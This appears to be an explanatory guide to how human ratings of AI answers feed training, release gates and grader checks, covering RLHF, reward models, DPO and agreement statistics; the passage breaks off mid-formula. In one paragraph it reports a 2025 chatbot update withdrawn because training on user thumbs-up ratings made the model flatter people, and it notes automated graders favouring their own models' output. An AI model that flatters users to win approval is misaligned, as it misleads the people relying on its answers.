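# When human judgments of AI outputs can drive training and release decisions, and when they should stay advisory

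## What human judgments of AI outputs are and what they can be used for

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect human judgments of the models' answers. The people who give these judgments, called raters, include paid workers, subject experts, ordinary users and panels of the public. They record which answer they prefer, how good an answer is, or what is wrong with it. Developers use the judgments to train models, make release decisions and check automated graders, or they simply consult the judgments before making up their minds. Judgments that are good enough for one of these uses can be much too weak for another.

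Suppose someone asks a chatbot who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Spain won the final in Berlin on 14 July. One answer names Spain but puts the final in Munich on 13 July. Another gets the place and date right but names England as the winner. Under the rater instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, the first answer ranks higher, even though it has two errors and the second has one, because the user asked about the winner.

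The rater then scores the pair on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), with no zero, and justifies the score in a sentence or two. Between two and four other raters judge the same pair independently. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that lie closest together, average them and round the result. If four raters gave −3, −2, −2 and 1, the 1 would be dropped, the rest would average about −2.3, and the dataset would record −2 as the pair's preference label. A developer can use this label and some 40,000 others to train a model to give answers more like the first. The label does not record the wrong date, the wrong city or the fourth rater's disagreement.

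### The forms a judgment can take

Developers most often train on raters' choices between answers. The core intuition, as Lambert explains in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some rating scales have five points with a tie in the middle, and others have eight points with no tie, but before training, developers commonly reduce the ratings to which answer was preferred. Raters can also rank more than two answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

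A score is a judgment of a single answer. The InstructGPT raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no to narrower questions, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. Thumbs up and thumbs down are the crudest scores, but they come from users who wanted something from the answer, which paid raters usually did not. Written critiques also give reasons. In *CoVal* (2026), by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, members of the public wrote their own criteria for a good answer to a contested question and rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). An expert who spends a few hours with a new model and reports that something feels off is also making a judgment, though without a number.

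A preference label is relative. It marks the answer judged better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct.

### Four uses

A judgment is a training signal when it changes the model's behaviour automatically. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works in ChatGPT. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them (for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them), and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The weights on those signals shape the resulting model. In April 2025, an update to GPT‑4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

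A release gate is a rule that blocks a launch if a result falls short, regardless of anyone's opinion. For example, if a developer requires that users prefer a new version to the old one in at least half of all side-by-side comparisons, a result of 48% stops the launch. OpenAI described its safety evaluations as blocking in this sense. At the time, people weighed its expert testers' impressions against other results, and negative impressions did not automatically block a launch.

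A yardstick is a set of trusted human judgments against which a developer checks a cheaper method of evaluation, typically a language model that grades answers in place of people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows why this check is useful. In that study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to stored facts about the user for only one of them. On the 291 pairs where users had a clear favourite, an automated judge built on GPT‑5.2 picked that favourite 58.1% of the time. Always choosing the answer written without the stored facts would have scored 55.0%, or about nine fewer pairs. In a version of the test that combined both orders of presentation, the judge chose the personalised answer in 67.2% of pairs, while users chose it in 45.0%. A developer relying only on the automated judge would probably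 have concluded that users wanted more personalisation.

The remaining use is advisory, meaning that decision-makers read the judgments but no rule determines what they do in response. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. Researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

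The same human judgments can drive training or serve as advice. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, for example, have served both as a reward signal and as one of the figures people look at when they test a new version on a small group. A person using judgments as advice can notice that the question was odd or the sample lopsided before acting on them, whereas training usually applies them by calculation alone.

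### From preference labels to a trained model

The standard method for training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues described it in three steps and used about 40 contractors as raters.

1. Raters write good answers themselves, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this.
2. Raters rank answers that the model has produced, here on about 33,000 prompts. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number: a prediction of how highly raters would rate that answer.
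3. The first model answers prompts again, about 31,000 of them, and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds it close to where it started, since the reward model is only accurate on answers resembling those it learned from.

In step 3, the reward model scores outputs in place of the raters, but it is an imperfect substitute. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters did not agree with one another much more often than that. Ouyang and colleagues say the finished model follows the wishes of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

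To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs a rule that links the two. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. If the reward model gives the Spain answer 1.5 and the England answer −0.5, the gap is 2, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose Spain with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. During training, the loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had assigned to that choice. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the rater picks Spain and 2.13 if the rater picks England, and the larger loss leads to a larger adjustment to the scores.

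Two features of the formula matter later. First, it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, and neither a high reward nor a large gap means that an answer is good in any absolute sense. Second, when the gap is estimated from raters' choices, it reflects how many raters preferred each answer, not how strongly they preferred it. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the gap that fits best is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, whether all ten found the choice close and leaned slightly towards A, or seven were certain of A and three were certain of B.

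*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model and for reinforcement learning. The optimisation problem in step 3 has a known solution, in which the best model gives each answer its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalised. Solving for r shows that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the developer can train the language model on the preference labels directly. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely.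 The implied reward gap is then about 0.37, and the implied chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 59%, which further training would raise. The method takes less compute and is more stable than the three-step version, but the model still learns any flaws in the labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) notes that the method typically treats a pair that split the raters the same as one on which they were unanimous.

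### Raters who agree and are wrong

Whether labels deserve this kind of trust depends partly on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated measurement gives the same result, across raters or over time. Validity is how far a judgment measures what people take it to measure. Suppose five raters compare two answers to the question of whether an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. One answer says yes in a fluent paragraph that includes some history, and the other says no in a single line. All five raters grew up with the myth, so they choose the first answer, and they choose it again a month later. If people take these labels to measure accuracy, the labels are reliable but not valid.

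The labels here are perfectly reliable, and they are a valid measure of which answer these raters like, but they are worthless as a measure of which answer is true. Adding five hundred raters who believe the same myth would only make the error look better established. This is systematic bias, where the errors all lean the same way. Random label noise, such as occasional misclicks, tends to average out as labels accumulate.

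Raters can measure different things under one label without making a factual mistake. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much preference data may not contain preferences at all, gives the example of the word "helpful". One rater reads it as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. Each may answer very consistently from one session to the next, so all three would pass a consistency test. High reliability therefore does not establish validity. Low reliability does count against validity, though, because a measurement that gives different results when repeated is unlikely to track anything else very closely.

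Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions that developers usually leave unstated when they treat preference labels as ground truth: the rater has a preference about the answers, the rating task captures that preference, and combining labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

Each can fail separately. A rater comparing two routine greetings may have no preference but still have to choose one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often give opinions they don't hold when asked for one. A rater who does have a preference may report a different one when the wording changes, much as people make different treatment choices when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". And if raters disagree because they want different things, the average may not match what any of them wants.

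All three assumptions probably hold well enough when one answer is clearly better than the other. But developers increasingly ask raters about political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice, where a stable, shared standard is least likely. A reward model depends on all three assumptions because it reduces the judgments to a single number. Someone who reads the individual judgments can at least see when raters disagree and ask them why.

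### Where human labels still matter in 2026

People now supply a smaller part of the feedback than they did for InstructGPT. In mathematics and programming, a developer can check an answer against a known solution or run the code. For more open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the newer practice of rewarding answers by rubric. A language model checks the answer against each item in a list of explicit criteria, and the results are combined into a score. This extends automatic training well beyond tasks with a right answer, but the training then depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

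*JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies human preference labels and rubrics as the two main forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and the two can be used together. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, uses pairwise preference labels to train both a rubric writer and an automated grader, rewarding them when their scores rank the human-preferred answer first. In *CoVal*, the public's criteria were turned into a scoring rubric, and 982 raters then ranked new answers to test whether the scores matched people's preferences. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons, which is better than chance but too low for the scores to replace human rankings.

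The personalisation study supports the same conclusion. Its best predictor learned from users' own choices how much weight to put on each criterion. It reached 72.8% accuracy on people it had not seen before, against 59.6% for an automated judge that had the criteria but not the learned weights. The judge lacked information about how much users cared about each criterion, which the researchers had to get from users. As market evidence, Wang and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models available to do it. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

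## Choosing the question, the raters and the answer format

Before any rater sees an answer, the developer decides what to ask, whom to ask, which replies to allow and how much time to give each judgment. Mistakes in these choices are hard to find later, because a label doesn't show whether the question was clear.

### What the question means to each rater

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, quotes one of their instruction guides, which describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors compare four answers and give each a single score from 1 to 7, according to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono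 segrete*, an Italian summary of the leak. A warm answer with a wrong dosage and a cold answer with the right one could both get a 4, and a reward model trained on such scores would learn to score the two equally. The contractors must also note at least three points on which the answers meet or miss the expected behaviour. Someone who reads those notes can see which fault a rater had in mind.

Splitting the score into separate questions helps only if raters read each question the same way. The three raters from Ghafouri and colleagues, who each take "helpful" to mean something different (informative, supportive or actionable), would still disagree, and consistency tests would not show why. A low agreement figure also does not show whether raters read the question differently or want different things. The developer should rewrite a question that raters read differently, but if they read it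 alike and value different things, it may make sense to train models that adapt to different people.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to find out, including interviews and differential item functioning, an idea from psychological and educational testing. A test question functions differently for two groups when equally able pupils from each group have different chances of getting it right. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be harder for children who have never seen the game. In a rating task, the developer can ask several questions about each answer and check whether one group's ratings on any question are out of line with its ratings on the others.

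Suppose raters in two countries score the same 300 answers from 1 to 7 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. Among answers that both groups gave an average of about 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, helpfulness averages 5.6 in one country and 4.3 in the other. General strictness cannot explain the gap, because a strict group would have marked down the other three qualities too. If the gap is widest on answers that offer sympathy but no next step, the lower-scoring group probably takes "helpful" to mean "actionable".

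This method works only for groups that someone has thought to compare, and it finds nothing if each reading is equally common in every country. It also cannot rule out that the two groups understand the word the same way but value sympathy differently. Interviews can help. A researcher asks a rater to restate the question in their own words, think aloud while comparing two answers, and say what would have changed their verdict. A dozen such interviews cost little compared with relabelling a dataset.

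Narrower questions usually produce more agreement. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts judge 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The experts answered 21 questions drawn from four published or new rating schemes. Typical agreement between two experts, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether it tried to explore the other person's experience. It was only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of that experience, since raters have to infer understanding but can see advice and questions in the text.

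Adding questions has diminishing returns, though. One of the schemes asked nine questions, including six on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine questions, an expert's ratings on the other eight predicted more than 90% of the variation, so the full set provided perhaps two or three distinct pieces of information.

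A developer can also define a question so tightly that it stops measuring what anyone cares about. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the case of a research team that sorted television programmes by violence. The team worked hard to get its raters to agree, and they did, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a crime-fighting lawman. A rule that counts people being hit or knocked over might well produce such a result, and raters could apply it almost without error.

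Kraus and Kroll therefore recommend exact definitions for things that anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, and ordinary words for judgments that depend on people's own experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. That seems right, but the developer still has to work out which kind of judgment the decision needs. A precise rule suits "Does the answer name a source for the dosage?", but for "Would this answer upset you?" it would replace the rater's reaction with the rule-writer's.

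### Crowds, experts and the people concerned

The empathy study also shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings, and the researchers compared the median of the three expert ratings with 2,844 ratings from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. For three of the datasets, the crowd ratings came from earlier studies. The experts got a brief overview and then the same questions and scales as the crowd, so better instructions do not explain the difference between the two groups' ratings.

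Agreement between the crowd and the experts ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The median among the experts was 0.58. (The paper reports the crowd-expert figures inconsistently. Its results for single questions reach 0.70, and its discussion gives the median as 0.20, although the median of the listed values is 0.33.) The crowd's average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions, a systematic bias that adding more crowd workers would not remove.

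Their written reasons help explain the gap. In one conversation the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts judged the reply dismissive because it turned one person's trouble into something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but the others marked it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave credit for good intentions. Training did not close the gap in one dataset, where crowd workers had up to an hour of it, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Their agreement with the experts on whether a reply explored the other person's experience was 0.51, compared with 0.76 between experts.

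There are reasons not to treat the experts' ratings as the truth. All three experts are authors of the paper, and one trained with another, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared school of thought. In one dataset, the people who asked for support also rated the replies. On six of nine questions, the crowd matched these ratings better than the experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's and the support seekers' ratings and made them look alike. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether people feel heard has little reason to prefer an expert's guess to the rating of the person who received the reply. Experts are better placed to judge whether a reply follows good practice, which a distressed person may not notice or may even dislike.

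Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did, with a median agreement of 0.60. However, its prompt included three examples with expert scores, which gave it some information about the experts' standard. For a developer who wants a cheap substitute for expert judgment, untrained people are not necessarily a safer choice than a model.

Experts disagree with one another even on important questions. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT‑5 model than from the older GPT‑4o. But the clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared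 with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The conversations were deliberately difficult, so agreement on everyday ones might be higher. The comparison between the two models is probably reliable despite this much disagreement, because the difference is large and based on hundreds of answers in each category. A single clinician's verdict on a single answer is much less reliable. If such verdicts were used for training, the model would sometimes learn from a judgment that another clinician would have reversed.

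*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models do professional work, found similar agreement in very different fields. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, compared work by AI models with work by human experts on 220 tasks, without being told which was which. Their agreement was 70.8%, a figure that includes partial agreement. Each verdict is scored 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's work, and the agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. If one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement.

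In ten pairs of verdicts, the graders might agree completely in five, split between a tie and a winner in four, and choose opposite winners in one. If a split between a tie and a winner counts as half an agreement, the agreement rate is (5 + 4 × 0.5 + 0) / 10, or 70%, although the graders gave the same verdict only half the time. Similarly, with a rate of 70.8%, the graders could have given identical verdicts anywhere from about 42% to 71% of the time, depending on how often only one grader called a tie.

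The graders probably disagreed partly because the question was broad. They considered structure, style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer overall, stood out for layout and formatting, and GPT‑5 for accuracy. Two accountants could agree that one spreadsheet is neat but has the wrong total and that another is ugly but correct, and still disagree about which is better. Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders to justify their choices in detail, which made it possible to separate these reasons afterwards.

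Expert judgment is also expensive. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. That is roughly a working year of expert time per model. Few developers will pay that much for training data. The cost is easier to justify for a benchmark or a final test before release, where a few hundred careful judgments may be enough.

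### Scores, pairs, ties and "cannot judge"

The crowd's generosity in the empathy study would matter more with some answer formats than with others. If a developer requires an average of at least 5 out of 7 before release, a model could pass with generous raters who give it 5.3 and fail with strict raters who give it 4.6. If each rater instead compares the new model with the old one, generosity mostly cancels out because the same rater is generous to both answers. But a comparison shows only which answer is better, so for a question like "is this dosage safe?" the developer needs a judgment of each answer on its own.

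Head-to-head comparisons and individual scores can produce different winners. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people sometimes choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher. A developer who plans to decide by head-to-head wins should therefore collect comparisons rather than infer the winners from scores.

Researchers also have to decide what to offer a rater who has no clear choice. The scale in the Euro 2024 example had no zero, so every rater had to lean one way. This prevents raters from choosing a tie to save effort, but it also records a preference for those who can't tell. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results shift dramatically when researchers add a "don't know" option.

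A single "tie" button is only a partial solution. Raters may press it because both answers are good, because both are bad, or because they know too little about a subject such as tax law to judge. Separate options for "equally good", "both unacceptable" and "cannot judge" let the developer distinguish these cases. If 40% of raters choose "cannot judge" on tax questions, the developer needs different raters, because statistical treatment of the other 60% can't fix the problem.

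A harder problem arises when a rater understands an answer but thinks two labels are reasonable. Suppose 100 people must label a sarcastic answer as toxic or not toxic. Forty are sure it is toxic, 30 are sure it isn't, and 30 think either label is defensible. If those last 30 split evenly, the result is 55 to 45, the same as if 55 people were sure it was toxic and 45 were sure it wasn't. A platform that hides any answer at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic should hide this one in the first case, where the share is 70%, and leave it up in the second, where the share is 55%. But the platform can't distinguish the two cases if it sees only the forced choices, because the totals are identical.

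Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If the instructions don't say what a rater should do when several labels seem reasonable, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same forced choices. They propose response sets instead, in which a rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. In the toxicity example, the 30 undecided people would mark both "toxic" and "not toxic", which would reveal the difference between the two groups.

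They then tested whether this affects the choice of an automated judge, using eight commercial language models and 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the models were compared with people's response sets instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching human decisions about which comments to suppress. A model and a person may interpret a comment in the same two ways but give different answers when they can choose only one. Forced choice counts this as a disagreement about the comment.

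However, Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices, so they simulated the human response sets in this experiment. They assumed that some share of the people who had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and they varied that share over the range they had measured in the language models. For the fluency of summaries, that range was about 10% to 53%. When the assumed share stayed below 20% to 30%, the best of the forced-choice measures did nearly as well as response sets, and on some tasks both approaches led to the same choice of judge. The experiment therefore shows that forced choice can badly distort the ranking of automated judges, but finding out how often it does so would require measuring how people actually resolve these cases.

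The easiest precaution is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option with a stated meaning, such as "choose this if both labels are reasonable". If a developer already has thousands of forced choices, it can ask people to label about 100 of the items twice, once by picking a single label and once by marking every reasonable label, and use the results to correct the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having every reasonable label marked for all items. Marking every reasonable label takes raters more effort, so a developer might reserve it for the benchmark labels and use simpler questions for bulk training data.

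### Time, instructions and raters who use AI

Good questions do not help much if raters have no time to think about them. Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure among the conditions that push people towards snap judgments. A rater given ten minutes to compare two long reports that need an hour will tend to judge them on what is quickly visible, such as length, headings and tone. Raters with the same deadline are likely to take similar shortcuts, so they may agree with each other even when their judgments are shallow.

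Ratings are harder to compare when instructions are unclear or keep changing. In Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of the Project Lily reporting, one contractor says the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. If a guideline on warmth changes in March, a 5 from February and a 5 from April may mean different things. Recording the guideline version with each label would at least let a developer separate them. Longer guidelines may not help, because crowd workers on small tasks tend not to read complex ones, as Kumar and colleagues note.

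Some raters use AI to do their work for them. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal documents, one of which describes projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that companies had dismissed people for using AI, and one admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

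Four anonymous people cannot show how common any of this is, but we can work out how each behaviour would affect the labels. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 77%. If one in ten deliberately picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%. Both behaviours make the preference look weaker, but A still wins. Raters who consult the same chatbot could shift the result together in either direction, and they might agree with one another more often. If the developer then used these labels to check an automated grader, it would partly be checking one language model against another.

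Raters who rely on a chatbot may favour the chatbot's own style. The automated grader in *GDPval*, built on GPT‑5, agreed less with human experts when judging work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. A contractor who asks ChatGPT to choose between two ChatGPT answers might pass on the same bias in what is recorded as a human judgment.

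Raters who use chatbots to do their work are hard to catch. The internal instructions that Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and work that arrives suspiciously fast, and they judge these signs together. Most of the signs appear only in written text, so a rater who just clicks on A or B leaves little evidence besides the time taken. Asking for a written reason gives the developer more to check, but writing reasons is also the task a tired rater is most tempted to give to a chatbot.

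Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to detect. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds with feedback, short tasks, and a small pilot in which someone examines the disagreements one by one. Suppose six raters label 50 pairs in a pilot and disagree about 20. Interviews with the raters show that eight disagreements come from an unclear rule about missing sources, five from running out of time, and seven from real differences in taste. The developer can rewrite the rule, extend the time limit, and run a second pilot to check whether the first 13 disagreements are gone. The seven differences in taste should stay in the data.

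## Measuring how far raters agree

A count of disagreements, such as the 20 in that pilot, means little without knowing how often the raters would have agreed by chance. That depends on how many options they had and how often they chose each one.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. With three or more raters, researchers usually average it over every pair of raters. Some instead report the share of items on which all raters agree, and the two figures can differ widely. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of automated graders for AI agents, three people judged 150 pairs of outputs. They were unanimous on 77, or 51%. On each of the other 73, two agreed and one dissented, so one of the three pairings of raters matched. Averaged over pairings, agreement was 68%.

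Neither figure allows for luck. Two raters who toss coins agree half the time on a choice between two answers, but only a quarter of the time on a choice among four. In an early RLHF project described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers choosing among four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, which is much better than 60% on a choice between two. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, puts such figures on a common scale:

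κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept choosing the options in the same proportions but ignored the items. For each option, pe includes the product of the two raters' shares, and these products are added together. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything lower. If the researchers chose all four positions equally often, their kappa was (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. If two raters choose between only two answers, and both choose each answer equally often, pe is 0.50 and they need 73% agreement to reach a similar kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.46.

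Kappa can be much lower when raters use one option more than the other. Suppose two raters compare a new model with an old one on 200 prompts, and each prefers the new model on 160 of them (80%). Both choose the new model on 133 prompts, both choose the old one on 13, and they disagree on the other 54. They still agree 73% of the time. But they would now agree 68% of the time by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa falls to (0.73 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.16.

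These raters may have been careful, but they rarely agreed on which prompts the old model handled better. The first rater preferred the old model on 40 prompts, and the second agreed on 13 of those, when 8 would be expected by chance. A developer can still use these labels to learn which model people prefer overall, because both raters favour the new model by the same margin, but can't rely on them to find the prompts on which the new model got worse.

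Kappa also depends on how the analyst codes the choices. If the new model's answer appeared on the left half the time, each rater probably chose "left" about half the time. Kappa for the same 200 judgments is about 0.46 when calculated on left and right instead of new and old. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which categories they used.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI assistants use remembered preferences, reports an extreme case in which one person accepted all 200 pairs in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but given how often each accepted, chance alone would produce the same agreement, so kappa was 0. The one rejected pair is the only evidence about whether they could spot a bad pair, and they disagreed on it.

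*SpecEval* (2025), in which raters judged whether models' answers complied with written rules, attributes its low kappas to the fact that most answers complied. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the raters could recognise a violation. Adding more suspected violations to the sample would help show whether they could.

Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, discuss this effect, called prevalence, and another called bias, in which the two raters favour different options. Bias can push kappa up. If one rater prefers the new model 60% of the time and the other only 40%, they would agree 48% of the time by chance, so 73% agreement yields a kappa of 0.48. That is slightly higher than if neither rater favoured a model. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the counts behind the figure, which here are 133 and 13 agreements and the 54 disagreements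 split by direction.

### More raters, missing ratings and scores

Kraus and Kroll advise against relying on percent agreement. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters who have all rated every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing. Fleiss' kappa can also be used when different people rate different items, as long as each item has the same number of ratings.

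Large labelling projects nearly always have gaps, because raters come and go. Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts, and it copes with gaps, any number of raters, and scores as well as categories:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. De is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. For categories, two different labels count as a disagreement of 1. For scores, analysts usually square the difference, so 2 against 6 counts 16 times as much as 5 against 6.

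Suppose three answers each receive two scores on a scale from 1 to 7: 2 and 3 for the first answer, 5 and 6 for the second, and 6 and 6 for the third. The squared differences within answers are 1, 1 and 0, and average 0.67. Over all 15 pairs of the six scores, the average squared difference is 6.13. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67 / 6.13, or 0.89. If an analyst treats the scores as unrelated categories, a 5 and a 6 count as a complete disagreement and alpha drops to 0.17. A fourth answer with only one score would drop out of the calculation.

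When the same panel gives every answer a numerical score, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(raters) is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) is the variance from everything else, including mistakes and personal taste. If the variances are 2.0 for answers, 0.5 for raters and 1.5 for the rest, the ICC is 2.0 / 4.0, or 0.50. If only the ranking of the answers matters, the analyst can leave out V(raters), because strictness lowers every answer's score equally. The ICC is then 2.0 / 3.5, or 0.57. V(raters) should stay in when a release rule requires an average score of at least 5.

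An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of the panel's average, which is higher because individual errors partly cancel. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100 and reported an ICC of 0.996 for their average, which corresponds to about 0.965 for a single rater. Both figures are far higher than in most studies of AI answers.

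### Why the choice of items changes the result

The raters may have agreed so closely partly because good answers were easy to tell from bad ones. The answers came from a version of GPT‑2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which probably gave some sensible answers and many hopeless ones. Agreement this close is still unusual on a 100-point scale, and it would be good to see another team repeat the result.

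The ICC depends on how much the items differ, as well as on the raters. Suppose the panel with an ICC of 0.50 now scores answers from several strong models, and the variance between answers falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The raters are as strict and error-prone as before, but their ICC falls to 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.20.

The same thing happens with choices between two answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of Reddit post summaries, the researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. If they chose both sides equally often, their kappa was 0.30 on the hard pairs and 0.60 on the easy ones. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the pairs, but their judgments were then no longer independent.

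A developer's raters may therefore seem to get worse as its models get better. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reward models predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. The paper suggests two possible reasons, that better answers are harder to tell apart and that the training data contained few of them. A fall in agreement does not show that raters have become careless unless the earlier and later pairs were similarly difficult to judge.

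A vendor can reach 90% rater agreement by including many pairs in which one answer is gibberish. The figure would be accurate, but a developer would learn little from it about how well the same raters could distinguish between two good answers.

### Turning agreement into an error rate

If one answer in each pair is right and raters make their mistakes independently, agreement reveals how often they are right. Let p be the probability that a rater picks the right answer. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, and with only two options, two wrong choices always match:

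agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

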